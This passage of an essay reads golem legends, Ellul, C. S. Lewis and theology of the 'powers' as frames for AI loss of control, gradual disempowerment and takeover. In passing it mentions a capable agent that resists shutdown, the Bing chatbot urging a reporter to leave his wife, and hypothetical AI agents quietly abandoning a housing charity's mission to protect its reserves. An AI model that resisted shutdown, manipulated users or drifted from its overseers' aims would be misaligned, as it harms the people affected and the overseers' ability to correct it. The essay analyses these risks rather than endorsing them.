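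For the medieval makers, a more impressive golem was better evidence of its maker's standing, which is nearly the opposite of displacement. AI companies likewise gain standing when a new model impresses people. But the medieval makers took their golems apart at once, so they never found out whether they would have kept their standing if they had left a golem intact.

### A letter that the maker must be able to reach

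Hebrew spells *emet*, "truth", with the letters aleph, mem and tav. Without the aleph, the word becomes *met*, "dead". Jeremiah's golem removes the aleph as a warning about God, and goes on talking. In later legends, the word on the golem's forehead refers to the golem itself, so erasing the aleph kills it.

The first story of a golem that must be stopped quickly is about Elijah of Chełm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi. Dauber quotes an account that he credits to Elijah's descendant Tsvi Ashkenazi. In it, a parchment with God's name on the golem's forehead gives it life, and it keeps growing larger and stronger. Elijah becomes afraid that it "might cause havoc and destruction" and tears the parchment off. The golem collapses like a clod of earth and scratches his face as it falls. Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden, who told the story in a memoir of 1748, wrote that Elijah feared for the whole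 universe. In both versions, Elijah acts because of the harm he expects, before the golem has hurt anyone.

In 1808 Jacob Grimm, the fairy-tale collector, published a version in which a man carelessly lets his golem grow until he can no longer reach the letter on its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots so that it will bend down. When it does, he erases the letter, but the clay falls on him and crushes him. Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, had already reported this ending in a letter of 1674, as a story that Polish Jews told about Elijah. These dates agree with Scholem's view, which Idel reports in *Golem*, that the dangerous golem is a late idea, perhaps from the seventeenth century.

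*Leap of faith*, in Jewish News, says the first lesson of the legend for AI may be that people need to be able to turn it off. Grimm's golem had a working off-switch, a letter on its forehead that could be erased, but the golem kept growing. Part of the trouble was that its owner had no reason to erase the letter at first, when the golem was a strong servant of ordinary height, and could hardly reach it by the time he had a good one. If the forehead started at 1.6 metres and rose 2 centimetres a week, a man who could reach 2.1 metres would have 25 weeks to erase the letter.

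The golem's weight was the other problem, since a larger golem does more damage when it falls. Supermarkets whose shelves would be empty within a week of switching off their AI agents have the same problem. The remedy in both cases is to limit the golem's size, or how much depends on the agents, while stopping them would still do little harm.

When its master tells it to take off his boots, the golem bends down without guarding its forehead, and the trick works. The argument for sudden loss of control involves a capable agent that resists shutdown, and such an agent would suspect the order. The legend therefore covers the easier case, in which the machine does not resist and people still fail to stop it safely.

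Dauber goes further and argues that a golem's maker inevitably loses control because he must use God's name, which was never under his control. This fits the Chełm story but not the older recipes, in which makers also worked with sacred letters but could unmake the golem just by walking in the opposite direction.

### The servant of Prague

Rabbi Judah Loew, known as the Maharal, lived in Prague in the sixteenth century, but the stories of his golem came later. No Hebrew book from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century mentions the golem, and the first printed versions, by Jewish authors writing in German, date from the 1830s and 1840s. Some Orthodox Jews still believe that he made one. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* evaluates six supposed proofs that an anonymous contributor offered to a rabbinic journal. According to Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, the Chełm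 story was just as popular in the nineteenth century, and the Prague version displaced it only around 1900.

Leopold Weisel's 1847 version, available in English on Sefaria, begins by praising golems as servants. They "do not eat, they do not drink, and do not need wages", and they do not answer back when their master scolds them. Loew's golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets. Every Friday Loew takes God's name out of its mouth so that it will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem tears down houses, throws rocks and uproots trees.

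People run to fetch Loew, but the Sabbath has begun, and Jewish law forbids making and destroying on that day. Whether the ban applies yet depends on the Old New Synagogue, because it is the oldest in the city, and its congregation has not begun its Sabbath prayers. Loew runs out, pulls the name from the golem's mouth, and never makes another.

Loew had a good routine of switching his servant off every week, which also proved that he could. Weisel's plot depends on the one week he missed, and it also shows that a maker may need permission to switch the servant off. A hospital could be in Loew's position if only the software supplier had the right to suspend a faulty system and the supplier's office was closed for the weekend.

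The best-known golem, who defends the ghetto against mobs, comes from a 1909 book by Yudl Rosenberg, who falsely claimed to have found a 300-year-old manuscript. Rubin describes this golem as reasonable in a literal-minded way, and notes that Rosenberg barely hints at an escape. Paul Wegener's 1920 film and H. Leivick's 1921 play made the golem violent again, and writers on technology usually have this violent version in mind.

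### From clay to computers

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In his short book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he identifies three points where cybernetics bears on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the way people and machines work together. On the first, he asks whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays against the God who made him. An omnipotent God could not lose, so Wiener thinks either the game is a sham or God is less than omnipotent.

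A human inventor is only a "limited creator" and can lose a game to his own creation. Wiener's example is a program for playing checkers (draughts) by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scores each legal move by how much command of the board, mobility and number of pieces it secures, giving these weights of, for instance, nine, four and four. After a run of games it changes the weights, perhaps to ten, three and two, to favour the positions that tended to lead to wins. After about a day of this it could fairly consistently beat Samuel, who had written every line of the program without foreseeing how it would play.

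Samuel was no expert at checkers, and after more practice he could win again. Even while he was losing, he could have switched the machine off, so the program had surpassed him but had not escaped his control. People kept playing chess after machines mastered it because they play it for its own sake, though Wiener's chess-playing friends had expected them to lose interest. People run hospitals for the patients, so they would have a much stronger reason to hand a hospital over to a machine that ran it better.

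Rubin points out that the golem has only a "minuscule part" in Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.*, despite the title. Wiener prefers to illustrate the dangers of machines with other tales, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. That story illustrates literal obedience better than any golem legend. Wiener also denies, in a passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, that the future will be "a comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us.

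Scholem took the comparison with the golem more seriously, though he made it partly as a joke. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, finished a new computer, he suggested that its builder, Chaim Pekeris, call it Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed on the condition that Scholem come and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the speech he gave on June 17, 1965. Scholem said that the old golem worked by combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters and that the new one needed only 0 and 1, a simplification the old mystics would have welcomed. He also expected computers to shrink, unlike the Prague golem, which grew.

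Scholem also doubted that the Prague golem could correct its mistakes. The new one seemed able to learn and improve, and he congratulated its makers on that. But a machine that corrects itself can also move away from what its maker expects, as Samuel's program suggests. Scholem ended by telling the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

### The golem at the Vatican

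Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss represents the Chief Rabbinate of Israel in its dealings with the Vatican. He describes the two sides' high-level discussions on AI in *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (The Times of Israel, 2026), published two days after the pope presented "Magnifica Humanitas". Weiss writes that he began with the Maharal and the golem instead of algorithms because anyone who wants to understand the existential risk of AI "must look at the original robot". The CJN's *do ai rabbis dream of electric herring* reports that he urged the Church to think of AI less as Babel and more as the golem of Prague.

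Weiss supports this with the history of the word "robot", which the Prague writer Karel Čapek introduced in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* His brother Josef had coined it from a Slavic word for forced labour. In a 1935 interview quoted by Sefaria, Karel called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production". But Weiss treats the Maharal's golem as a sixteenth-century precedent, although the story was first told about that sixteenth-century rabbi in the nineteenth century. It cannot show that Jews of the Maharal's time foresaw the problem, though Arnold's letter shows that some in the next century worried about a servant too big to stop.

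His advice to the Church is still good, because a golem, unlike a tower, can keep acting when its maker wants it to stop. The Babel story still fits the companies better, because a golem's maker is usually a single scholar without investors.

The difference affects who is to blame. In November 2026 Leo told a group of AI researchers that machines are tools, not persons, and warned that giving AI systems rights could hide human responsibility. The columnist Joan Cwaik, in Perfil's *El golem no contestaba* (2026), finds the same principle in the golem stories, that behind every machine is a person who must answer for what it does. The legends support him up to a point. Zeira recognises the silent man as a colleague's work, and nobody in Prague puts the golem on trial. But everyone in Prague knew whose golem it was. When one company trains a model, another builds an agent on it and a third gives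 the agent access to its accounts, people may agree that someone is responsible without knowing who.

### Why the golem never governs

At its worst the golem wrecks a street or kills its master. Nobody takes orders from it, and after it falls, the rabbi and the town council still have their authority. The golem legends are therefore about losing control of a servant, not about being ruled by one. Čapek had to change the story to show servants taking power from humans. His robots are intelligent and numerous, and they rise up together against the humans who depend on their work.

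The golem does not rule partly because it cannot speak. A rabbi writing in 1560 held that people can make a creature but only God can give it speech, and in most of the legends the golem is mute. Governing is mostly done with words, such as laws, verdicts and orders, so a mute giant can frighten a city but cannot administer it. Reconstructing Judaism's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem* contrasts the golem, which can think, plan and act but cannot talk, with language models, which answer questions. AI agents now both talk and act, so they don't have the limitation that helped keep the golem a servant.

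The golem also had little standing in Jewish law. Ashkenazi considered whether one could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer and, according to Dauber, firmly decided that it could not. If a golem cannot be counted for prayer, it is unlikely to qualify as a judge.

Byron Sherwin, an American rabbi, tried to extend the legend to questions of rule. In *Golems Among Us* (2004), which Rubin reviews, Sherwin calls corporations golems because the words of the law create them and can undo them. He wants courts to stop treating them as persons, so that owners and managers would have to answer for what they do. He also lists signs that it is time to stop creating, including that "the creatures we invent to serve us end up as our masters". Rubin replies, reasonably, that it would be wiser to stop well before that.

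Rubin also corrects Sherwin, who defends technology by appealing to a Talmudic saying that humans can be God's partners in creation. In context, the saying describes a judge who gives a completely true verdict as God's partner, even if he sits for only an hour. If Rubin is right, the saying is about judging rather than engineering, and people who built a superb machine and let it decide their court cases would have given up the work that makes them God's partners.

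Only Jeremiah's golem comes close to governing. It can talk, and it understands the danger better than Jeremiah does. When he asks it for a solution, it gives him instructions and he follows them exactly. It uses this authority to have itself destroyed, which its makers had not thought of doing.

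## Jacques Ellul on human subjection to technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) described how people come under the rule of their own methods, rather than of a golem or other creature. Ellul taught for most of his career at the University of Bordeaux and was a lay theologian in the Reformed Church. His best-known book was published in French in 1954 and in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. Ellul says little about computers in it, but several writers now apply it to AI.

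### Technique and machines

Ellul defines technique as the "totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. Examples include a lathe, a filing system, a sprinter's training plan and an advertising campaign. Machines are the purest case of technique, but Ellul calls it a radical error to equate the two.

Ellul explains the difference using the nineteenth century. Factory owners introduced machines into a society unprepared for them, which led to slums, noise and exhaustion. Planners and managers then rebuilt housing, working hours and training to suit the machines. People suffered less, but they also lost their distance from the machinery. A weaver could hate the loom and still live his own life at home, but once efficient methods also govern how he rests, votes and raises his children, technique "ceases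 to be external to man and becomes his very substance".

Catholic teaching of the same period took a more hopeful view. *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026) explains that the Second Vatican Council treated technology as an external object at humans' disposal for carrying out God's command to subdue the earth. On this view, humans are vice-regents who can pick up a tool or put it down. Ellul would object that people cannot so easily give up the habits of mind by which they choose their tools.

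### How methods spread without anyone's decision

Ellul's first feature of technique is that the choice of the most efficient method is automatic. He compares it to asking whether three or four is larger, which is not a matter of personal preference. A surgeon who learns that one operation saves more patients than another has nothing left to decide. The choice is automatic only where people already agree on what to measure. Parents choosing between two schools still have a real choice, until someone compares the schools only by exam scores.

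Technique also grows because both its successes and its failures lead to more technique. Frank Elwell gives the example of cars in *Technique and Control* (2026), a study of Ellul's sociology. Advances in making cars led to advances in mass production, logistics and precision engineering. Cars also brought pollution and traffic jams, which engineers and planners tried to solve with further techniques. Ellul thought this growth needed no great inventors, since small improvements by thousands of people would be enough.

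The parts of technique are linked, so a change in one forces changes in others. Ellul's example is the English textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. The spinning jenny then let spinners produce more yarn than weavers could use, which led to the power loom. For the same reason, Ellul doubted that people could keep the good techniques and discard the bad. He argued that police must watch everybody if they want to be sure of catching every criminal.

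Technique spreads across the world and into every kind of activity. Ellul devotes a long chapter to what he calls human techniques, including propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and amusement.

Finally, Ellul holds that technique is not subject to outside judgment. People may object on moral grounds, but in his account their objections do not count, because moral judgments differ from person to person and technicians want ends they can calculate. Ellul (1980) goes further in *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, and argues that technology "has become a system". He adds that the system lacks feedback, because people treat the harm a technique does with another technique instead of going back to change the first. By Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which requires such feedback, a society in that state would not control its own methods.

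This last feature, which Ellul calls autonomy, is the hardest to accept, since a method has no will. It is more plausible as a claim about people. Those who see a good reason to refuse an efficient method seldom have the power to do so, and the people with that power would lose money, votes or a war if they refused.

### How people adapt

In such a society nobody needs to seize power, because people fit themselves to the system. Ellul describes an average man whose workplace is clean and whose employer has taken care to reduce his fatigue, yet who works all day under pressure at something he does not understand. In the evening he goes to the cinema, where for an hour or two he becomes a hero who "kills the villain, and masters life's absurdities". The film, itself a technique, makes the other techniques bearable, so he can face the next day.

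According to Elwell, Ellul thought modern work separates thought from action, because a front office decides and everyone else carries out its decisions. Workers often tell researchers that they are satisfied, which Ellul attributes to numbness. He may be right about some of them. But if contentment and misery both count as evidence for the theory, surveys of workers cannot test it.

Ellul grants that technique has freed people from much hunger, cold and disease, but he objects that they have exchanged natural necessity for an artificial one that is just as harsh and less obvious. He adds that they forget what the exchange was for. Technical progress was once meant to bring comfort and health, but the physicists at Los Alamos lived in a desert because their experiments were too dangerous to conduct anywhere else.

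Engineers proposed to restore human mastery with more technique, including what people in the 1950s called "thinking machines". Ellul quotes the French writer Pierre de Latil on the automatic pilot, which corrects deviations from its course without any human knowing they occurred. Ellul calls such devices merely "techniques of the second degree". He would presumably have said the same of using one AI system to supervise another. This dismissal is too quick, because a smoke alarm is also a technical answer to a technical problem, and it saves lives. But people who rely on a device to notice errors get less practice at noticing them.

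### An override that nobody uses

A county uses software to decide how many hours of home care each elderly or disabled applicant will get. Caseworkers may overrule it whenever they think it is wrong, and the county says so in its leaflets. Each caseworker must close 30 cases a day. It takes 12 minutes to accept the software's figure and an hour to overrule it, because the caseworker has to write out her reasons and find a supervisor to sign them.

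In the first year, the staff overrule one decision in 20. The supplier uses their corrections to improve the software, so fewer of its decisions look wrong in the second year. The county then connects the software to its payroll and to the care agencies' rotas, so overruling a decision now disrupts three schedules. Experienced caseworkers retire, and their replacements have never assessed anyone without the software's figure on the screen. By the fifth year, nobody overrules any decisions. When a councillor asks whether the hours are fair, the department tells her only that the error rate has fallen.

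The caseworkers have abdicated their authority, but nobody took it from them, and any of them could still use it tomorrow. As in the hospital whose doctors sign every ranking, most of the blame belongs to the managers, who set the target of 30 cases. The managers might defend the target by pointing out that a neighbouring county closes 35.

Caseworkers who never override the software may have given up their judgment, or they may agree with the software because it is right. The county could find out by inserting an absurd figure, such as two hours of care a week for a man who cannot get out of bed, and withdrawing it before it reached him. If caseworkers stopped the figure, they would still be exercising judgment and would have been agreeing with the software until then. If they let it through, the override would not be a real check on the software. Ellul's theory gives good reasons to expect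 them to let it through, but the county would have to run the test to know.

### Cain's city and the garden without tools

Ellul left sin and salvation out of *The Technological Society* and discussed them in his theological books. He meant *The Meaning of the City* (1970) as the theological counterpart to his sociology.

Ellul traces the technical society back to Cain. After Cain murders his brother, God condemns him to wander but marks him so that nobody will kill him. Cain instead settles down and builds the first city in the Bible, which he names after his son Enoch. Ellul reads this as a refusal to rely on God's mark. Cain wants to provide his own safety, and in the city he can live without depending on God. For Ellul, the builders of Babel continue this project, and the technical society is its modern form. Humans built it so that they could be self-sufficient, but they find "no exit"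 from it, as he writes in his sociological work.

Ellul's theology therefore adds the fault that his sociology leaves out, which is human overreach. It also includes a way out. The Bible ends with a city, the new Jerusalem, and Ellul takes this to mean that God will adopt even the work by which humans tried to do without him. Ellul also influenced Walter Wink, an American theologian who wrote about the "powers" of the New Testament.

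In an essay on the opening chapters of Genesis, Ellul denied that dominion had anything to do with technique. In his reading, Adam lacked nothing in Eden, so he had no need of efficient methods, and he ruled the animals by speech, as God creates by speech. Tools and necessity came after the Fall. If so, nobody can defend AI as the latest way of obeying the command to subdue the earth. But this reading is hard to maintain, because in Genesis 2:15 God puts the man in the garden to till it before the Fall. Ellul replied that this tilling served no practical need. But Middleton's woman who keeps goats has to know how to keep them, and it would be odd to exclude that skill from her rule over them.

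### C. S. Lewis and the Conditioners

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis reached a similar conclusion, but in his argument some humans still rule over others. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) begins with the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Paying for a flight does not give a passenger power of his own, because the owners can refuse to carry him and other people can use aeroplanes to bomb him. Lewis concludes that what we call humanity's power over nature is a power of some people over others, "with Nature as its instrument". He does not think better morals or public ownership would change this, because a government would then hold the power over its people.

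He then considers later generations. A generation that learned to shape its descendants by breeding, education and propaganda would rule everyone who came after it. Later generations might have better machines, but their ancestors would have already decided how they would use them. Even within the ruling generation, only a few people would do the shaping, so the conquest of nature would end in "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

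Lewis calls these few the Conditioners. Earlier teachers passed on a moral law that bound them too, which Lewis calls the Tao and finds in many civilisations. The Conditioners decide what sort of conscience other people will have, so they can't consult conscience to make the decision. They are left with whatever impulses they happen to feel, and those come from nature, through "heredity, digestion, the weather, and the association of ideas". Nature thus rules the Conditioners and, through them, everybody else.

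The first two steps are persuasive, but the last is weaker than Lewis thought. Someone who can alter values still has values while deciding what to alter. A mother who knows that evolution explains her love for her child still loves the child, and if she could choose its temperament, she would probably choose out of love. Lewis would say that she has no right to regard that love as good unless she accepts the Tao. That may be true, but his conclusion was about what the Conditioners would do, and her love can guide her choice even if she has no right to call it good.

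Lewis describes the process as an attempt to "lay down our human prerogative" while also keeping it, which is close to abdication. In his account, a few people actually rule the rest for a time before the end, whereas Ellul thinks the people at the top have adapted to technique as thoroughly as everyone else. Lewis is therefore the better guide to Pope Leo XIV's worry that a few people will choose the values of AI, and Ellul to what Leo calls the technocratic paradigm.

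McKenzie (2021), in *Sons of Disobedience and their Machines*, draws on both of them for an evangelical account of AI. McKenzie argues that humans are fallen, so whatever imitates human thought imitates fallen thought, and that programmers pass their sin on through the program. On this view, people should fear "the ones programming and running the machines" before they fear the machines. McKenzie also thinks that the command in Genesis to rule nature has turned into rule over "human capital", as companies and states sort people by how useful they are. The US military may not enlist anyone who scores below the 10th percentile on its entrance test, and McKenzie asks what work an AI economy would have for people who score that low. The article puts their number at over 3 million Americans, but a tenth of its US population figure of 329 million is nearly 33 million.

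McKenzie takes the phrase "technological society" from Ellul but not the explanation. In the article, sinful people at the top want power and use AI to get it. In Ellul, those people would face the same competitors even if they all repented. McKenzie also argues in a footnote that human sin makes hostile AI almost certain, and calls it ironic that our creation would rebel as we did. That does not follow, because what flawed makers produce can be flawed without being hostile, as a badly made bridge is.

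### The charge of determinism

Warning people about the most efficient method seems pointless if they cannot refuse it. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), groups Ellul with Martin Heidegger among thinkers who treat technology as a force with its own destiny. Feenberg objects that efficiency rarely determines a single design. Several designs usually work, and the interests of the people involved decide which one gets built.

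One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. American boilers exploded for decades, killing many passengers, until Congress required safer ones in 1852. Engineers had already known how to build them, but safety became part of the definition of a good boiler only after the law changed. Another example is Minitel, the network of home terminals that the French telephone service introduced in the 1980s to give people information. Users turned it into a way to message each other, often in search of romance, which its planners had not intended.

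Feenberg would say that someone at the county office chose to count cases. A union could demand that each overruling count as five cases, since it takes as long as five, and staff might be using the override again within a week. Elwell similarly criticizes Ellul for playing down the role of governments and companies. People in the US military decided, for their own reasons, to fund an early electronic computer to calculate the paths of shells, and later to fund the network that became the internet.

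Ellul could answer that safer boilers led to more steamboats, and that the union's rule would be one more technique for managing an office. But if he treats every successful act of resistance as further technique, no event could be evidence against his view.

He gives a better answer in his foreword to the American edition, where he compares his forecast to other sociological findings, which describe how people generally behave but leave individuals free to act differently. He writes that it will come true "if each one of us abdicates his responsibilities with regard to values". He names three things that could prove it wrong: a general war, a decision by enough people to assert their freedom, and an intervention by God. The foreword makes the book a warning rather than a prophecy, but it contradicts the last chapter, where Ellul calls it "vanity to pretend" that anyone can check or guide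 the technical world. His conduct fits the foreword. In the 1970s he campaigned against tourist development on the coast of Aquitaine, and he came to recommend an ethic of "non-power", in which people choose not to do everything they can.

### Ellul's theory and AI

Recent writers have mostly used Ellul to argue that the trouble with AI has already started. Demichelis (2026), in *Jacques Ellul*, an essay prompted by a new Italian edition of the 1954 book, complains that AI is spreading without any democratic decision or precaution. Demichelis describes handing decisions to machines as a form of alienation, in thought and in life generally. Azaïs, whose work Ill Will's *End of Technics* introduces, argues that AI's main effect is to ensure that a person "behaves and acts like a machine", rather than to replace the person. The caseworker who clicks "accept" 30 times a day is an example. Elwell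 applies the theory to social media, where algorithms adjust themselves to keep people watching and often favour extreme material, whether or not anyone at the company likes it. That example also supports Elwell's criticism of Ellul, because executives chose to maximise viewing time and could choose something else.

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, states the claim most boldly: philosophers such as Nick Bostrom discuss machines getting out of control as something that might happen, but on Ellul's account it already has. The claim depends on two meanings of "out of control". The county could switch off its software tonight, though it would have a very bad month, whereas nobody could switch off the system that Bostrom fears. If people treat the two cases as one, they may give up on the county's problem, which they can still solve.

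Ellul agrees with the theory of gradual disempowerment that people can lose power without a takeover, and that competition and the links between parts of society drive the process. But Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work has partly protected people so far, whereas Ellul never thought that being useful kept anyone free. Because factory managers needed the man on the assembly line, they studied and timed his movements and trained him to fit it.

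Ellul would also judge remedies differently from Kulveit and colleagues. A law that guaranteed every caseworker her job and salary would preserve some of the bargaining power that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. It would not satisfy Ellul, because a caseworker could still spend her whole career accepting the software's figures. He would want to know whether she could reject a figure without having to work late.

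## Principalities and powers, and institutions run by AI

New Testament writers describe forces that rule people but are not themselves people. They call them thrones, dominions, rulers and authorities or, in older English translations, principalities and powers. In the twentieth century several theologians, including Jacques Ellul, argued that these forces include states, companies and other institutions. Their theory now has a new application, because AI agents could run an institution with hardly any people in it.

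### Powers, guardians and beasts

Colossians lists thrones, dominions, rulers and powers among the things God created through and for Christ (1:16), and later says that Christ disarmed them (2:15). Yet Ephesians 6:12 tells Christians that they are struggling against rulers, authorities and "cosmic powers", not against flesh and blood. Interpreters usually reconcile these verses by saying that the powers have lost but are still in office. Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar, writes in a post for The New Atlantis that they "have not yet been deposed". Tradition credits both letters to Paul, though many scholars doubt that he wrote them.

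In Galatians 4, Paul compares people before Christ to an heir who is still a child. The boy owns the whole estate, but guardians and trustees run it, so until the date his father has set he is no better off than a slave. Humans who hold their office by appointment alone are in much the same position as this heir, who keeps his title while others make every decision. Paul compares the guardians to the *stoicheia*, a Greek word that can mean physical elements, basic principles or spirits. He is appalled that the Galatians, who are now grown heirs, want to serve them again, which is a kind of abdication.

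In Daniel 7, Daniel dreams of four beasts that come up out of the sea: a winged lion, a bear, a leopard with four heads, and a monster with iron teeth and ten horns. A figure in the dream explains that the beasts are kings. God holds court, destroys the fourth beast and takes away the rule of the others. Then someone "like a human being" arrives on the clouds and receives a dominion that will never end. Christians identify him with Jesus, though the figure who explains the dream says that the kingdom goes to the people of the holy ones.

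Genesis 1 put the beasts under humans, and the dream in Daniel 7 reverses that order until its last scene. The lion even receives a human mind, and the monster grows a horn with human eyes and a boastful mouth. But the beasts rule only by God's permission, and God ends their rule without human help. The vision therefore contains a promise that dominion will return to humans, but no instructions for regaining it.

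The previous chapter is more useful in practice. King Darius signs a decree forbidding prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days, and Daniel's enemies catch him praying to God. Darius tries until sunset to save Daniel, but under the law of the Medes and Persians a king cannot revoke his own decree, so Daniel goes to the lions. Darius is still king, but for that day he cannot control his government because of a decree he signed himself.

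### Created good, fallen and perhaps redeemable

The world wars led theologians to reconsider what Paul might have meant by the powers (Barkley, 2012). The Dutch theologian Hendrik Berkhof gave the most influential answer in a short book published in English in 1962. The psychologist Richard Beck discusses it in a series of posts (Beck (2013), *Christ and the Powers*). Berkhof counts customs, moral rules, courts and the state among the powers. He says God made them as "dikes" to protect creation from chaos, and they still do. They are fallen because people now treat them as the ultimate ground of life. Berkhof writes that "by holding the world together, they hold it away from God."

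John Howard Yoder, the American Mennonite who translated Berkhof's book, drew political conclusions from it. *Principalities and Powers* (Pitts, 2011) quotes him as saying of such structures, "We cannot live without them." Yoder also held that a structure is more than the sum of the people in it, so reforming each person would not necessarily reform the structure.

Berkhof's remedy is to reduce the powers to servants again. Beck comments that people now serve the nations, corporations and churches they built: "The created order has been reversed." In this account, human-made institutions displace people from rule without any machine.

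William Stringfellow was less hopeful. A Harvard-trained lawyer, he moved into a Harlem tenement in 1956 to represent poor clients. According to *Political demons* (Loftin, 2025), he thought that a demonic power acts as if it had a life of its own, gives its servants titles while subordinating them to its purposes, and has only death as its end. He thought the people at the top were its chief victims, "in nominal command, but bereft of dominion". King Darius was in a similar position when he could not revoke his own decree to save Daniel.

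It is unclear whether Stringfellow thought the powers could be restored. Loftin stresses that he called them fallen rather than inherently evil, but also describes Christians as praying for their downfall. The summary of *Stringfellow's Principalities and the Natures of Power* (2025) calls them "unredeemable". Berkhof and Yoder treat an oppressive institution as something to repair, whereas a reader of Stringfellow might only try to live decently inside it.

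### Wink on the spirit of an institution

Walter Wink, an American biblical scholar, published three books on the powers between 1984 and 1992. He had expected to translate the powers entirely into the terms of sociology and psychology, but something was always left over. He concluded that every power has an outer form, such as a church or an economy, and an inner spirit that drives and regulates it. "Neither pole is the cause of the other," he writes in a passage quoted by openDemocracy. His examples of powers, collected by the Center for Action and Contemplation, include a lumberyard, a city government and the Pentagon.

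Two lumberyards might have the same stock, prices and number of staff, but one replaces a warped board when a carpenter brings it back, while the other argues with him. A new employee learns how the yard treats customers within a week, though nobody has written it down. Wink would call this the yard's spirit. He would judge it by whether it serves human welfare, since he holds that God created every organisation for that purpose (Missio Alliance's *We are Not Overcome!*).

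Wink's critics mostly accept his observation but doubt his theory. Pitts finds his mixture of Jungian psychology, modern physics and biblical criticism "perhaps finally incoherent". Jacobs relies on Wink heavily, "though not uncritically", and suspects that pairs such as "spiritual and political" mislead modern readers because they divide what ancient writers experienced as one thing. Loftus (2017), in *New Gods Old Demons*, asks whether powers like technology are persons at all, and how one could be redeemed.

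*Background*, which reproduces a 2013 conference paper, argues that Wink's image of spiritual "depth" adds little and uses the idea of emergence instead. On this view, an institution arises from what people do together, much as a mind arises from brain cells, and then influences those people. In Revelation, Christ addresses letters to the "angels" of seven churches, and on this reading a church's angel repents when the church's members change how they think and act. The account explains clearly how an institution can be redeemed, but it assumes that the institution has people in it.

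### A landlord run by AI agents

Suppose a group of churches founded a housing association to provide homes for people on low wages. AI agents now choose the tenants for its 9,000 flats, set the rents, order repairs and take tenants to court when they fall behind on rent. Ten of its 300 employees remain, and an unpaid board meets once a month. The board has told the agents to obey the law, keep the flats full and never let the reserves fall below the level its loan requires. People with irregular wages miss payments more often, so the agents let fewer flats to them. After six years the reserves have doubled, and the share of tenants on low wages has fallen from 80% to 45%.

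By Wink's standard, the association should serve the people it was founded to house, but in practice it mostly protects its own reserves. Stringfellow regarded working for an institution's survival as idolatry, according to *The William Stringfellow Project* (2012), and here the agents do that work without believing in anything. The association stopped housing the poor without anyone deciding that it should. AI is not the whole cause, since human landlords with loans have gradually done the same.

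The spirit changes most under AI. In the old association, a repairs manager told every new colleague the unwritten rule that they never evicted anyone in December. When the staff left, the rule was lost. The nearest thing to a spirit now consists of the board's instructions, the records of past decisions and the tendencies of a model that another company trained. A board member could read the instructions in an hour and change a line, so they are easier to examine than an office culture. The model's tendencies are harder to examine, and every landlord who uses the model shares them.

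The association also has few members left who could repent. A reader who commented on Jacobs's post argued that only the people who exercise power can repent, not the powers themselves. If so, any repentance at the association has to come from the board, the ten employees or people outside.

Formally, the board can change everything. Suppose its chair asks for 500 flats to go to people with irregular wages, and the agents forecast that this would break the terms of the loan within two years. If the forecast is right, she is in Darius's position, because the board signed the loan and cannot cancel it alone. She also has no staff who could tell her if the forecast is wrong. But she could pay an outside accountant to check it, or ask the lender for new terms. Stringfellow's phrase about leaders without dominion fits her only if these attempts fail or she never makes them.

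Shutting the association down would leave 9,000 households without a landlord, which is the sort of chaos that Berkhof's dikes keep out. Shrinking it would be more useful. The board could cap the reserves and spend any surplus on lower rents. It could let a tenants' committee fill 1,000 of the flats without the agents, so that some people would still know how to allocate housing. It could also require an employee to meet each tenant facing eviction.

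Other people could resist too. Tenants could withhold their rent, which would put pressure on the association because it still depends on that income. They would lose that leverage if the government paid their rent directly. A human clerk who thought an eviction cruel could refuse to file it, and *Background* cites the principle from the Nuremberg trials that following orders is no defence. An AI agent might also refuse, if its developers had trained it to. But copies of the same model are likely to refuse much the same things, so if one copy accepts a cruel eviction, the others probably will too.

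The founding churches could also buy twenty flats and let them to people the agents turn away. Berkhof thought that a church's attacks on the powers achieve nothing unless its own life shows how people can live free of them. The flats would house few people, but if most of the tenants paid their rent, the board would have evidence against the agents' forecast.

The tenants fit the blogger pastormiles's description of managed units "in someone else's system". But they already fit it before AI arrived, and it is hard to say whose system it is now.

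### Demons in the machine

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, thinks demons may be working through technology. If they exist and want to draw people away from God, he reasons, they will use technology because it is the best way to get people's attention. He describes the internet as the nervous system of a mind that people are building without knowing it, and writes that "something is crawling towards the throne." Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, discusses Kingsnorth's argument in Mere Orthodoxy.

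That would be usurpation in the fullest sense, but Kingsnorth is less clear about what part humans play in it. He compares building AI to a "Faust-like summoning", which would be overreach, since Faust knowingly bargains with the devil. But he also writes that "Nobody has to consent." People who did not know what they were building would be more like victims of fraud than like Faust.

Shutt thinks that nobody will know whether Kingsnorth is right until the end of time, but he finds support for him in the Bible and in recent events. He connects human pride with demonic power through Babel, Isaiah 14 and Ephesians 6:12. He adds that AI developers report nightmares, unlike the makers of electric cars, and that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. He also says that most fears about AI involve deception, and that Christians call the devil the father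 of lies.

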